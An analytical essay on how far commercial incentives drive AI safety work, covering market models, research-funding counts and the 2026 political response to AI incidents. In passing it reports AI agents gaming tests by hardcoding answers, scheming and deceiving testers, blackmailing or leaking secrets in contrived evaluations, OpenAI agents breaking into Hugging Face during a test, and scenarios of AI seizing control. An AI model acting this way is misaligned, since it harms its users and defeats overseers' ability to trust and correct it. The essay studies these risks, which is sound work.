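The history of RLHF is mostly about chatbots, whose users can read each answer before acting on it. Businesses increasingly want agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent might write and run software or pay a company's suppliers. If it lies about what it has done, the customer may not find out until the damage is serious.

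Many of the faults that worry safety researchers look like product defects. A programmer doesn't want an agent that passes tests by writing the expected answers into the code, and a bank doesn't want one that leaks account details. Scheming, in which a system hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, would be worse for either customer. Some people argue that poor alignment is already the biggest obstacle to selling agents, and that the largest future revenues will come from businesses automating office work. Unlike some chatbot users, these buyers don't care whether a system is charming or flatters them.

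A buyer might prefer a risky agent anyway. Suppose a careful agent would save a business $1 million a year in labour. A more capable one would save $1.5 million, but has a 2% chance each year of concealing a mistake that costs the business $10 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the more capable agent still saves an expected $1.3 million, and the business buys it.

If the agent handles larger payments and a concealed mistake could cost $40 million, the expected loss rises to $800,000 and the careful agent becomes the better buy. This is the strongest reason to expect that demand for alignment will grow as businesses give agents more authority. But a business counts only its own losses, so if $30 million of the $40 million would fall on other people who could not recover it, the business would again choose the more capable agent.

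The developer also has to decide where to spend its money. Suppose $10 million spent on making an agent more honest would bring in $15 million, while the same sum spent on making it cheaper to run would bring in $20 million. Both projects make money, but a company with a limited number of engineers and chips will start with the more profitable one. A breakthrough in performance or price would usually earn more than one in alignment. But companies have already worked so hard on performance and price that further gains may be hard to find. For a company that can't afford to train the largest models, making a more trustworthy agent may be the best way to compete.

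Buyers would also have difficulty recognising safe agents. If a company found a way to prove that its system was aligned, perhaps only a few hundred people in the world could check the proof. Customers could rely on an expert body, as they do with many other products, but the company would have to persuade that body first. Without such a check, customers would judge mostly by experience, and a scheming system would have reason to behave well in everyday work.

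Customers may still pay to avoid a fault that has not yet harmed them. If researchers repeatedly showed AI systems carrying out well-planned thefts in the laboratory, a bank might want evidence that its own agent wouldn't do the same. Buying an aligned agent protects the bank's own money, whereas buying from a company with a good environmental record mostly benefits others. In 2025, however, some users switched to more capable models even though those models sometimes lied to them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the example of the business that accepts a 2% risk for more capable software.

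### Danger to users and owners

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argues more generally that an unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents fall mainly on people who don't use it, as they might if a virus escaped from a laboratory. People will fly, for example, only if the value of flying outweighs the danger of a crash, so those who fly will be better off on average, although some of them will die.

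The argument can be put in symbols. Suppose a technology gives its user a gain g, and there is a chance r of an accident that would cost the user u and everyone else e. The user will adopt it if g is greater than r × u. It makes the world worse if g is less than r × (u + e). People will therefore adopt a harmful technology when

g / (u + e) < r < g / u

When e is small, as it is for many ordinary products, the range is narrow, so a technology slightly too dangerous for the world will soon be too dangerous for its users. Garfinkel adds that making technology safer is largely an engineering problem, and that everyone has some incentive to solve it. He expects the harm to outsiders to shrink over time, unless an early disaster leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. He worries more about technologies that do great harm when they work as intended.

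Because extinction would kill a company's owners too, some people conclude that rational, well-informed developers would have no clear reason to race towards it. They see ignorance as a bigger problem than companies' incentive to disregard harm to others, so they would put more effort into predicting what AI will do and less into making companies pay for the risk.

But the same formula shows why owners might take the risk. Suppose an owner would gain $100,000 from deploying a dangerous system and, like the Americans in Jones's calculation, would accept a 1% chance of death for that amount. If an accident would kill only the owner and one bystander who values life equally, the harmful range runs from 0.5% to 1%. If it would also kill 8 billion other people who value their lives as highly, the range runs from about one in a trillion to 1%. Fear for their own lives would stop owners from accepting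 more than a 1% risk, but not from accepting a 0.9% risk that no outsider would want them to take.

AI Impacts describes people who care about humanity's survival but still contribute to the danger. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such AI systems have bad motives and are gradually taking resources and power from humanity. But hiring one AI lawyer contributes very little to that process, so the client chooses the AI and saves $9,900.

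Another person is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model anyone has built, which has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage this person's career. If it ended their career completely, cancelling would make sense only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 times their career, and they value it at less than ten times.

Competition makes the sacrifice look even less worthwhile. If there is a 90% chance that another company will deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, cancelling the project reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. To justify cancelling, the developer would have to value humanity's future more than 1,000 times as much as their career.

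AI Impacts also points out that the danger may take decades to appear. An AI system that mined coal as aggressively as possible could make money for a mining company for years before it gained enough resources to be destructive, and until then the mine's owners would have little financial reason to stop it. Garfinkel's argument works best when the harm is immediate and the user suffers much of it, because customers will then stop buying the product.

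Garfinkel himself treats weapons of mass destruction as an exception, because they can be so valuable to a government that it will accept an unusually large risk of an accident. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland. There was no nuclear explosion, but the weapons endangered people on Danish territory despite Denmark's nuclear-free policy. The United States eventually relied on missiles and submarines instead, which supports Garfinkel's view that users have some reason to make a dangerous technology safer. Until then, Denmark had little power to reduce the danger. Powerful AI would be a similar exception if governments believed it could decide a war.

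### Competition that raises safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that competition can also push businesses to spend more on safety. In the paper's model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, which use it to serve their own customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's, much as Air Canada's chatbot embarrassed the airline.

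The provider first decides how many examples of safe behavior to train its model on. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the price of access and decides how many examples of its own to add. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Everyone tries to maximise profit and takes the earlier decisions as given.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of examples the provider uses and k is the number the firm adds. The last term is the cost of accidents that better training could have prevented, where b sets how expensive those accidents are and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The provider's data is less relevant to the firm's business, so ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is a half, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the firm's own. The remaining cost, a, would exist even if the model were perfectly trained.

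The firm adds data until one more example would cost as much as it saves. If the provider hasn't already supplied enough, this gives

k + n^ρ = (βbS / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of an example and S is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs per unit rise. When β is 1, accidents that are four times as expensive lead the firm to want twice as much safety data.

A firm with lower accident costs can sell more cheaply and win customers from its rivals. It gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch firms. The firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their combined profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented market where β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately similar. It uses the amount of safety data that each of two competing firms would choose as the baseline, set to 100.

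| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data each firm chooses | 100 | 83 |
| Amount that would maximise the industry's profit | 87 | 54 |
| Amount that would maximise profit plus consumers' gains | 115 | 86 |

With five firms, each uses 53% more safety data than a cartel maximizing the industry's profit would choose. With two, the excess is 15%. But each of the five firms uses less safety data than each of the two, because adding competitors also cuts the sales and profits that make safety worth paying for.

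Firms in both of these markets also spend less than would be best for the industry and its consumers together, but they spend too much if their products are similar enough. With five firms and a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the 0.5 in the table, they would use about 9% more data than is best for the two groups together. This calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so it can't be used to determine how much safety the public should want.

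The provider's safety work helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through access fees. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider can bargain for half of the gain, and ρ is a half. As long as the firms are also adding data, the provider will then use only a quarter of the examples that would maximise everyone's combined profit. Each firm has to make up the difference with its own data, so each pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The firms would gain by paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately and nothing in the bargaining makes them do so.

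When Tsoy extends the model to include several competing providers, the firms pay lower fees but safety investment stays the same. The pressure to be safer comes from competition among the businesses that use AI, not among its developers. The result is therefore compatible with the race between developers described in the previous section.

The model covers only small, frequent errors that developers can reduce by training on more data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Using a larger value of b would not extend the model to them, because the calculations assume that accident costs are small compared with the value of what the firms sell, and a disaster that bankrupted the firms would violate that assumption. The firms in the model also know how much accidents cost and how quickly more data prevents them, whereas there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate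 either number.

Tsoy's results therefore support the convergence view for product safety, but provide little direct evidence about catastrophe. A supporter could argue that the data firms buy to prevent bad legal advice would also make an AI less likely to escape control. That may be true, but it depends on how AI systems learn, which the model doesn't include. When Tsoy extends the model to several kinds of safety, each firm decides separately how much to spend on each kind. If a kind of failure costs the firm nothing, its b is zero, and under the formula the firm spends nothing on preventing it.

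## The view that the overlap rises and falls with visible failures

A company that has just lost customers over a misbehaving AI has more reason to prevent the next failure than a company whose products have caused no trouble. On the intermediate view, companies invest in safety to the extent that recent, visible failures make it profitable. Commercial work then reduces the risk of catastrophe, but by an amount that can change within months.

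Unlike the businesses in Tsoy's model, AI developers have to guess what accidents will cost them, and they revise their guesses when something goes wrong in public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Supporters of the intermediate view think developers had little commercial reason to fund work relevant to catastrophe before the break-in and have a much stronger one now.

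### What a company would buy anyway

A company will spend money on safety until the next dollar would earn more by making its models more capable. Suppose a dollar spent on capability returns $2, and the next dollar spent on safety returns F / T. T is the amount of safety work the company already has, in millions of dollars, and F reflects how expensive the company expects failures to be. The company stops adding safety work when F / T = 2, which means T = F / 2.

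If F is 200, the company wants $100 million of safety work. If a public failure raises F to 300, it wants $150 million, and if people then forget the failure and F falls to 120, it wants $60 million. The danger affects spending only if it changes what the company expects failures to cost.

Donors who want to reduce the danger have to allow for this response. Suppose the company would buy 100 units of research on monitoring AI systems for signs of misbehavior, at $1 million a unit. If a charity pays for 30 units and gives away the results, the company buys only 70 and the total is still 100. The charity's $30 million adds no research, and it leaves the company with $30 million that it may spend on capability.

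The result depends on what the charity pays for, as the table shows.

| The charity supplies | The company buys | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 30 units of the same research | 70 | 100 |
| 30 units that are half as useful to the company | 85 | 115 |
| 30 units of a kind the company would never buy | 100 | 130 |
| 130 units of the same research | 0 | 130 |

A charity can therefore add to the total by funding work that has no commercial use, or by supplying more research than the company would ever want. It can also fund research sooner. If the company would have waited two years to buy the same research, the charity provides two years of extra protection, even though the eventual total is the same. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), which treats alignment as both a commercial and a safety matter, recommends that institutions acting in the public interest think systematically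 about how to make their support effective.

Companies can also respond to better safety research by building more dangerous systems, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, this cancels the whole benefit when the people running an AI lab consider life without AI as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Let C be the capability the lab chooses and S the amount of safety research, and suppose the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The lab values its AI in proportion to C if people survive, and values both extinction and life without AI at zero. It therefore maximizes C × e^(−C/S) by choosing C = S. The chance of survival is then e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety research anyone does.

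A lab that valued life without AI would build a weaker system or none, though more safety research could lead it to build one it otherwise wouldn't have. Safety research helps more when capability has a limit. If capability (C) cannot exceed 10, raising safety (S) from 20 to 40 increases the chance of survival from 61% to 78%, because the lab can't use the extra safety to build a stronger system.

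### Public alarm as a thermostat

Visible failures by AI systems also alarm governments and the public, who then press for more safety work. If the work succeeds, they see fewer failures and the pressure fades. Supporters of the intermediate view compare this to a thermostat. A thermostat beside a radiator may turn the heating off while the rest of the house is cold. Similarly, if AI systems learn to behave well only where people are looking, alarm may subside while the danger remains.

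Suppose the number of visible incidents a year is 1,000 / T, where T is now everyone's total safety effort, and governments tolerate ten incidents a year. They will press companies until T reaches 100. If a charity contributes 30 units, incidents fall below ten and governments relax until companies contribute only 70. If new models are twice as dangerous, incidents double to 20, and governments press companies until total effort reaches 200 and incidents return to ten.

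Real governments are unlikely to aim for an exact number of incidents. If the effort by governments and companies is ten times the number of incidents, the charity's 30 units raise the total to about 116, so only roughly half of its contribution is added to the total. Political reactions are also slow and uneven, so effort can stay too low for years or rise further than necessary after a frightening event.

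This second balance can reduce the benefit even of work that no company would have bought. If the charity's research prevents incidents that would have alarmed the public, companies face less pressure, and some of the benefit is lost. Research that has no effect on today's incidents avoids this problem. Examples include ways of checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty, and ambitious attempts to align systems that don't exist yet.

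### When people can no longer learn from failure

Both balances require people to survive a failure and learn from it. The intermediate view divides AI development into three phases according to whether that is possible.

| Phase | What AI systems could do | What a serious failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They could not take control from people, even without special safeguards | An incident that outsiders can see and investigate |
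| 2 | They could take control, but safeguards prevent it | An attempt that the company detects and stops |
| 3 | They could take control despite the safeguards | Lasting loss of human control |

In phase 1, customers can leave after a failure and governments can change the rules. In phase 2, a failure may never become public because the company catches it internally. The commercial signal therefore weakens just as safeguards become essential. In phase 3 there is no commercial signal, since nobody could sue, regulate or switch to a competitor. People would then depend on the systems being aligned, or at least accepting correction. Nobody knows where the boundaries between phases lie, and a company could cross one without noticing.

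There may also be few useful warnings in phase 1. One side of the debate in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* argues that there is only a very narrow range of capability in which an AI could frighten people but still fail at a takeover. The other side replies that an AI, like a human, could kill many people without being able to take over a country. Modern systems are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes botched attempts more likely.

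*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that clearer warnings may come but says most will probably be ambiguous. It compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury poisoning is the cause. It argues that a warning would help more if people had already prepared to understand it.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives a more general account of why people might not learn in time. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if they can keep working this way, so efforts to prevent extinction should concentrate on cases where they can't. These cases include a sudden leap in capability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its testers, but he considers some more ordinary breakdowns of the design process at least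 as likely.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers still have the same problems. He thinks RLHF has a similar effect, because it rewards an AI when a human evaluator sees nothing wrong.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly and its plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real, less deadly case. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm emerged only after decades of large-scale use, so drivers would have had no reason to return it to the seller.

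Some goals are hard to test. A campaigner can discover by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to learn this way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. An AI trained on measurable results may therefore become better at persuading people without becoming better at helping them.

One objection is that organisations have always hidden their problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. Other critics object that trial and error can partly work, because people may learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems even if they have only one chance to get the first truly dangerous one right.

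Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tests the argument on an imagined AI that works like a thousand very clever people and has been trained to accept correction. Suspicious engineers watch its reasoning and set traps for it. Harms guesses that a sudden leap in capability has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception 50%, and confusion about what the engineers want 70%. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He describes the numbers as thinking out loud. He considers the project reckless and likely to fail, but doesn't think anyone can know that it would.

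Wentworth answers in the comments that training on an AI's outputs doesn't directly select for how it thinks, and that it may be easier for the AI to fake a search for its own faults than to carry one out. He adds that people who use one measurement as a proxy for another are often wrong about how the two are related. But he allows that markets help some fields overcome hidden problems, provided enough customers can recognise those problems. Customers can't easily recognise a scheming agent, which limits what they can teach AI companies.

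### Whether to prevent small failures

If visible failures lead people to act, preventing small ones could leave the world less prepared for a large one. Some supporters of the intermediate view therefore think ordinary safety work may be useless or slightly harmful in phase 1. They call the harm slight because neglecting this work could also cause minor incidents early on, which would lead companies to make repairs that prevent more alarming incidents. These supporters would develop safeguards against uncooperative AI now but wait until phase 2 to install them.

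Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI until somebody solves these problems, so solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they don't understand. Dai thinks working on legible problems may therefore have low or even negative value, while making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

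Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting when they see an unsolved problem. A commenter doubts that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release flawed systems anyway, fixing a visible flaw makes the release safer without bringing it forward. Another commenter distrusts any argument that opposes a plain improvement because other people will respond badly to it. Work on current systems may also teach researchers skills they need for the less legible problems, as Christiano argued about RLHF.

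The case for not preventing failures also depends on enormous stakes and very uncertain political effects. Suppose an incident would kill 100 people but raise the chance of a good law by 5 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The incident would save an expected 50,000 lives. But nobody can measure how much an incident would change the chance of a good law. If it made the law less likely, the incident would kill 100 people and also raise the risk of the larger disaster.

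The 100 people would also have had no say. Whoever let the incident happen would be imposing a risk on outsiders for a benefit elsewhere, as critics accuse AI companies of doing. Some people who want to prepare for warning incidents would explicitly discourage anyone from manufacturing them. They also worry that exaggerating weak evidence will use up public trust before a serious warning arrives.

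The American response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how unpredictable the political effect of a visible failure can be. Two congressmen introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

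Alarm can also arise without an accident. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people familiar with the negotiations over another bill, a bipartisan one in the Senate. They said its main motivation was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If they are right, people who understand the danger can raise the alarm before anybody gets hurt.

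In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but warned that progress might be slow. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call this an apparent mandate, though it is unclear what Congress will do with it. The poll combined AI with data centers, and people may oppose data centers for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that vetoes, the Senate's 60-vote requirement and disagreements among Democrats will block many proposals.

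It also reports that leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. If the companies complied, Congress would hear about the internal failures expected in phase 2. CSET's *AI Accidents* similarly recommends that governments help companies share information about accidents and near misses. Aviation already works somewhat like this, with investigators studying crashes so that engineers can prevent the next one. Sharing information about near misses would give much of the warning that an accident does without anyone being harmed, although engineers would probably learn more from a technical report than voters would.

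It can also matter who does the safety work, which a count of research units doesn't capture. A company might replace a researcher who cares about catastrophe with one who mainly wants good scores on its safety tests. Both might produce 30 units of work, but the second might train a model to stop revealing a problem and then report the problem as fixed. Supporters of the intermediate view accept this, and most don't conclude that people worried about catastrophe should leave AI companies.

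### Safety that start-ups can sell

Supporters of the intermediate view advise donors to pay for work that companies have no reason to fund, especially political advocacy and research on verifying compliance with treaties. People who favor safety start-ups agree that markets price safety badly, but think businesses can spread protection further than charities can.

Their main argument is that start-ups can get safety methods adopted more easily than charities can. A charity that invents a better monitoring method has to hope that companies will read its paper and adopt the method. A start-up can sell the method as a product, which a bank can buy even if it has no view on human extinction. Once such a product is on sale, a government can also more easily require companies to use it.

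A request to an AI application may pass through filters, monitoring tools and software that chooses a model, as well as the developer's own safeguards. Supporters compare this with a card payment, where several companies can stop a fraud before the bank releases the money. Start-ups could add protection at many of these points without waiting for frontier developers to solve alignment.

Start-ups can also raise far more money than charities. Supporters estimate that venture capitalists invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025, and note that one young AI company raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year. Start-ups can offer employees shares, and they learn quickly from lost sales when a product isn't useful, whereas a charity can spend years on a method that nobody adopts.

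Supporters also dispute the assumption that somebody would have done profitable safety work anyway. Online payments had existed since the 1990s, but in their view nobody made them easy for programmers to use until Stripe was founded in 2010. If markets leave gaps open for that long, a start-up that brings a safety product to market even six months early may prevent real harm. This is a good reply to the example in which the company buys 30 fewer units, because in that example the company already knows what it needs and can get it.

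Critics answer that start-ups founded for safety tend to drift towards whatever sells. They cite Anthropic, which began with a focus on safety and now competes to build the most capable models. Supporters think there are too few examples to establish a pattern. Start-ups may also keep useful discoveries secret, though companies sometimes share them, as Volvo did when it gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt.

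Even a start-up that never drifted would depend on what customers wanted. Banks might pay for software that stops an agent from leaking account details, and the same software might catch an agent trying to escape control. A start-up would have much more trouble selling a method that worked only against escape attempts.

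## Which kinds of safety research companies have reason to fund

AI developers face the same difficulty as that start-up when they plan their research. Their published papers offer some evidence of how they choose between work that improves their products and work that would help only in a disaster.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It defines safe AI development as technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It includes 80 papers, each placed in the category that fits it best. The table uses the corrected figures, because faulty code made an earlier version miss some papers.

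| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train AI on human judgments, including judgments of work that people struggle to assess | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers what it knows and how it reasons | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
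| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make a system report what it believes | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build a misbehaving model on purpose and study it | 1 | 1% |
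| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, which cover the period up to mid-2024. The categories are broad. Human feedback includes both improvements to RLHF, which a company can use immediately, and debate, in which two copies of an AI criticise each other's reasoning and a person decides between them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would bring benefits soonest, so a large share for human feedback doesn't necessarily mean much work on supervising systems that are smarter than people.

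### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback offers all three incentives. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or produce illegal material and, as InstructGPT showed, much better at following instructions. Robustness has a similar appeal, because hospitals and carmakers won't buy a system that fails whenever something unusual happens.

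The incentives for interpretability are less direct. Most customers will never notice it, but impressive results attract skilled staff, and a company that understands its models may find ways to improve them. Some governments are considering rules that would require AI systems to explain their decisions. A company ahead in interpretability would find such rules easier to follow, though it might also worry that its progress would encourage governments to adopt them. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due more to its history and values than to any incentive shared by the industry.

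Companies may have reasons to avoid some research altogether. For example, researchers can study deception more safely by training a fairly simple model to deceive its users, then checking whether standard safety training removes the deception. In one such experiment, the model usually stayed deceptive. A company that publishes a result like this risks headlines about its deceptive AI and gives regulators evidence for stricter rules. It may also be in a weaker position in court after an accident, because it knew how such a product could go wrong. Companies may also have reason to avoid some research on power-seeking, because it would restrain an agent's tendency to plan ahead and persist, which customers want for tasks such as managing a supply chain.

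Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, since regulators increasingly ask for test results, but a company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because the tester may want to be hired again. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and charities should support independent evaluations however much companies spend on their own evaluations. An independent test adds something even when it duplicates a company's test exactly, so the usual concern about funding work that companies would do anyway doesn't apply.

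The study's main weakness is that it can't count unpublished research. Companies may keep a method secret because competitors would copy it or attackers would learn how to defeat it, and sometimes nobody bothers to write it up. Suppose a company does 50 projects on robustness and 50 on interpretability, but publishes only 5 of the robustness projects and 20 of the interpretability projects. A count of its papers would show four times as much work on interpretability. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness in particular gets more attention than the papers suggest.

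They analysed incentives partly to make up for this gap, but the analysis rests on their judgment. It also leaves out the values of founders and staff, although reducing AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies. The search also missed some published work. The zero for multi-agent safety is too low because DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate, but the papers about it didn't meet the search criteria.

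### Three fields that companies were expected to neglect

Delaney and colleagues forecast that companies would gain little new incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. To test these forecasts properly, someone would have to repeat the count for later years with the same criteria.

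*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the original three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model then sorted into eight categories. One category was the safety of agents, including how they interact. Strauss and colleagues found such work "notably absent" from the companies' output, even though agents were booming.

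That agrees with the forecast for multi-agent safety, but only for the first eight months after the original study. The method could also have missed relevant papers, because it put each paper in only one category. Several papers on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were categorized under alignment, and a paper on agents could have been too.

The forecast looks weakest for model organisms. Delaney and colleagues themselves noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered the method and might continue with it. In 2025 a group that included Anthropic researchers published fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail somebody or leak secrets. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used such scenarios to compare models from several developers. Across 100 decisions, OpenAI's o3-mini blackmailed or leaked in 1% of cases and Mistral-Large in 85%.

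These were ordinary models in contrived situations, so a strict definition of model organisms would exclude the work. But the work is the kind of alarming publicity that Delaney and colleagues thought would deter companies. Once a test allows comparisons between developers, a company whose models do well has a commercial reason to talk about it, though one company's interest doesn't mean the industry has changed.

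Strauss and colleagues had no category for safety by design, so their count doesn't measure it. The best-known funding came from the British government, whose Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme that aims to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below a set limit. Companies have little reason to fund similar work while deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, keeps producing better products. An alternative would probably be less capable at first, and nobody has developed one that could compete.

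### One AI with one user, or many with many

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that companies will solve the problem of making one AI serve one user, because that is what they sell, but will neglect the safety problems that arise when many AIs and many people interact.

Delaney and colleagues describe harms of this kind that have already occurred with simpler software. Algorithms that set fuel prices appear to have colluded to keep them high. In 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in ways that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market. Nobody wanted the crash, and it would have been hard to say whose program was at fault. A company that expects to escape blame has less to gain from preventing the next failure. Researchers would also need rival developers to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns.

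If ten petrol stations use software that learns to keep prices high, as in the fuel example, each owner has an AI that does what its user wants, but drivers pay more. The owners would lose money by fixing the problem, which makes this worse than a case of neglect. Collusion between AIs could also matter for catastrophic risk, because several plans for supervising powerful AI rely on one model to report another's misbehavior.

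Critch's argument is less convincing when one customer owns all the agents. A business that uses 100 agents to handle its accounts will complain if they interfere with one another, and its supplier will want to fix the problem. Blame is also easier to assign, as it was when agents that all belonged to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Companies therefore have a reason to make their own agents work together, but much less reason to study how those agents affect outsiders who deal with them.

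### Harm to people who keep using the product

Strauss and colleagues focused mainly on what happens after a company releases a model. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and attempts to influence users. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

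Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 4%, dealt with these areas, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578, or 6%. Companies published eight papers on misinformation, and universities published 53. Companies published six papers on influences such as persuasion and sycophancy, and universities published 16. None of the papers on these influences studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

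The gap almost disappears for accuracy, which includes false answers and coding errors. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy and universities 28, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Customers complain about false answers, but they are less likely to complain about a chatbot that flatters them, and one they can't stop using may be very profitable. Companies therefore give much less attention to a fault that harms customers if the customers like it or the seller profits from it.

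Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and also concern about extinction, which they think led researchers to look for danger inside the model and neglect how products affect people. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that companies neglect catastrophe. Both could be correct, because work on making a model follow instructions may do little to help a lonely teenager or prevent a disaster.

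Strauss and colleagues add that companies' records of conversations and failures are the best evidence of harm, and that companies have reason to keep them private because they could help people sue. Their count is therefore a better measure of what the public can learn than of how well companies protect users. A company might reduce false answers considerably without publishing anything, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that developers revise models in response to users' experiences.

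The keyword search is also crude. Only 26% of the papers it found on medicine were about safety, and it would miss relevant papers that used different words. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%, but Strauss and colleagues object to the subjects companies chose.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company may also claim credit for safety research when it has simply built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, and tried to measure how much opportunity there is for it by testing whether models that do better on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, are just the more capable ones.

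They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results of each test on a common scale, then combined them into one capability score for each model:

cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's result on the first test, measured from the average. Ren and colleagues chose the weights w using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so that the score separated the models as much as possible. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated.

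The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Hold a conversation the way people prefer | 0.79 |
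| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
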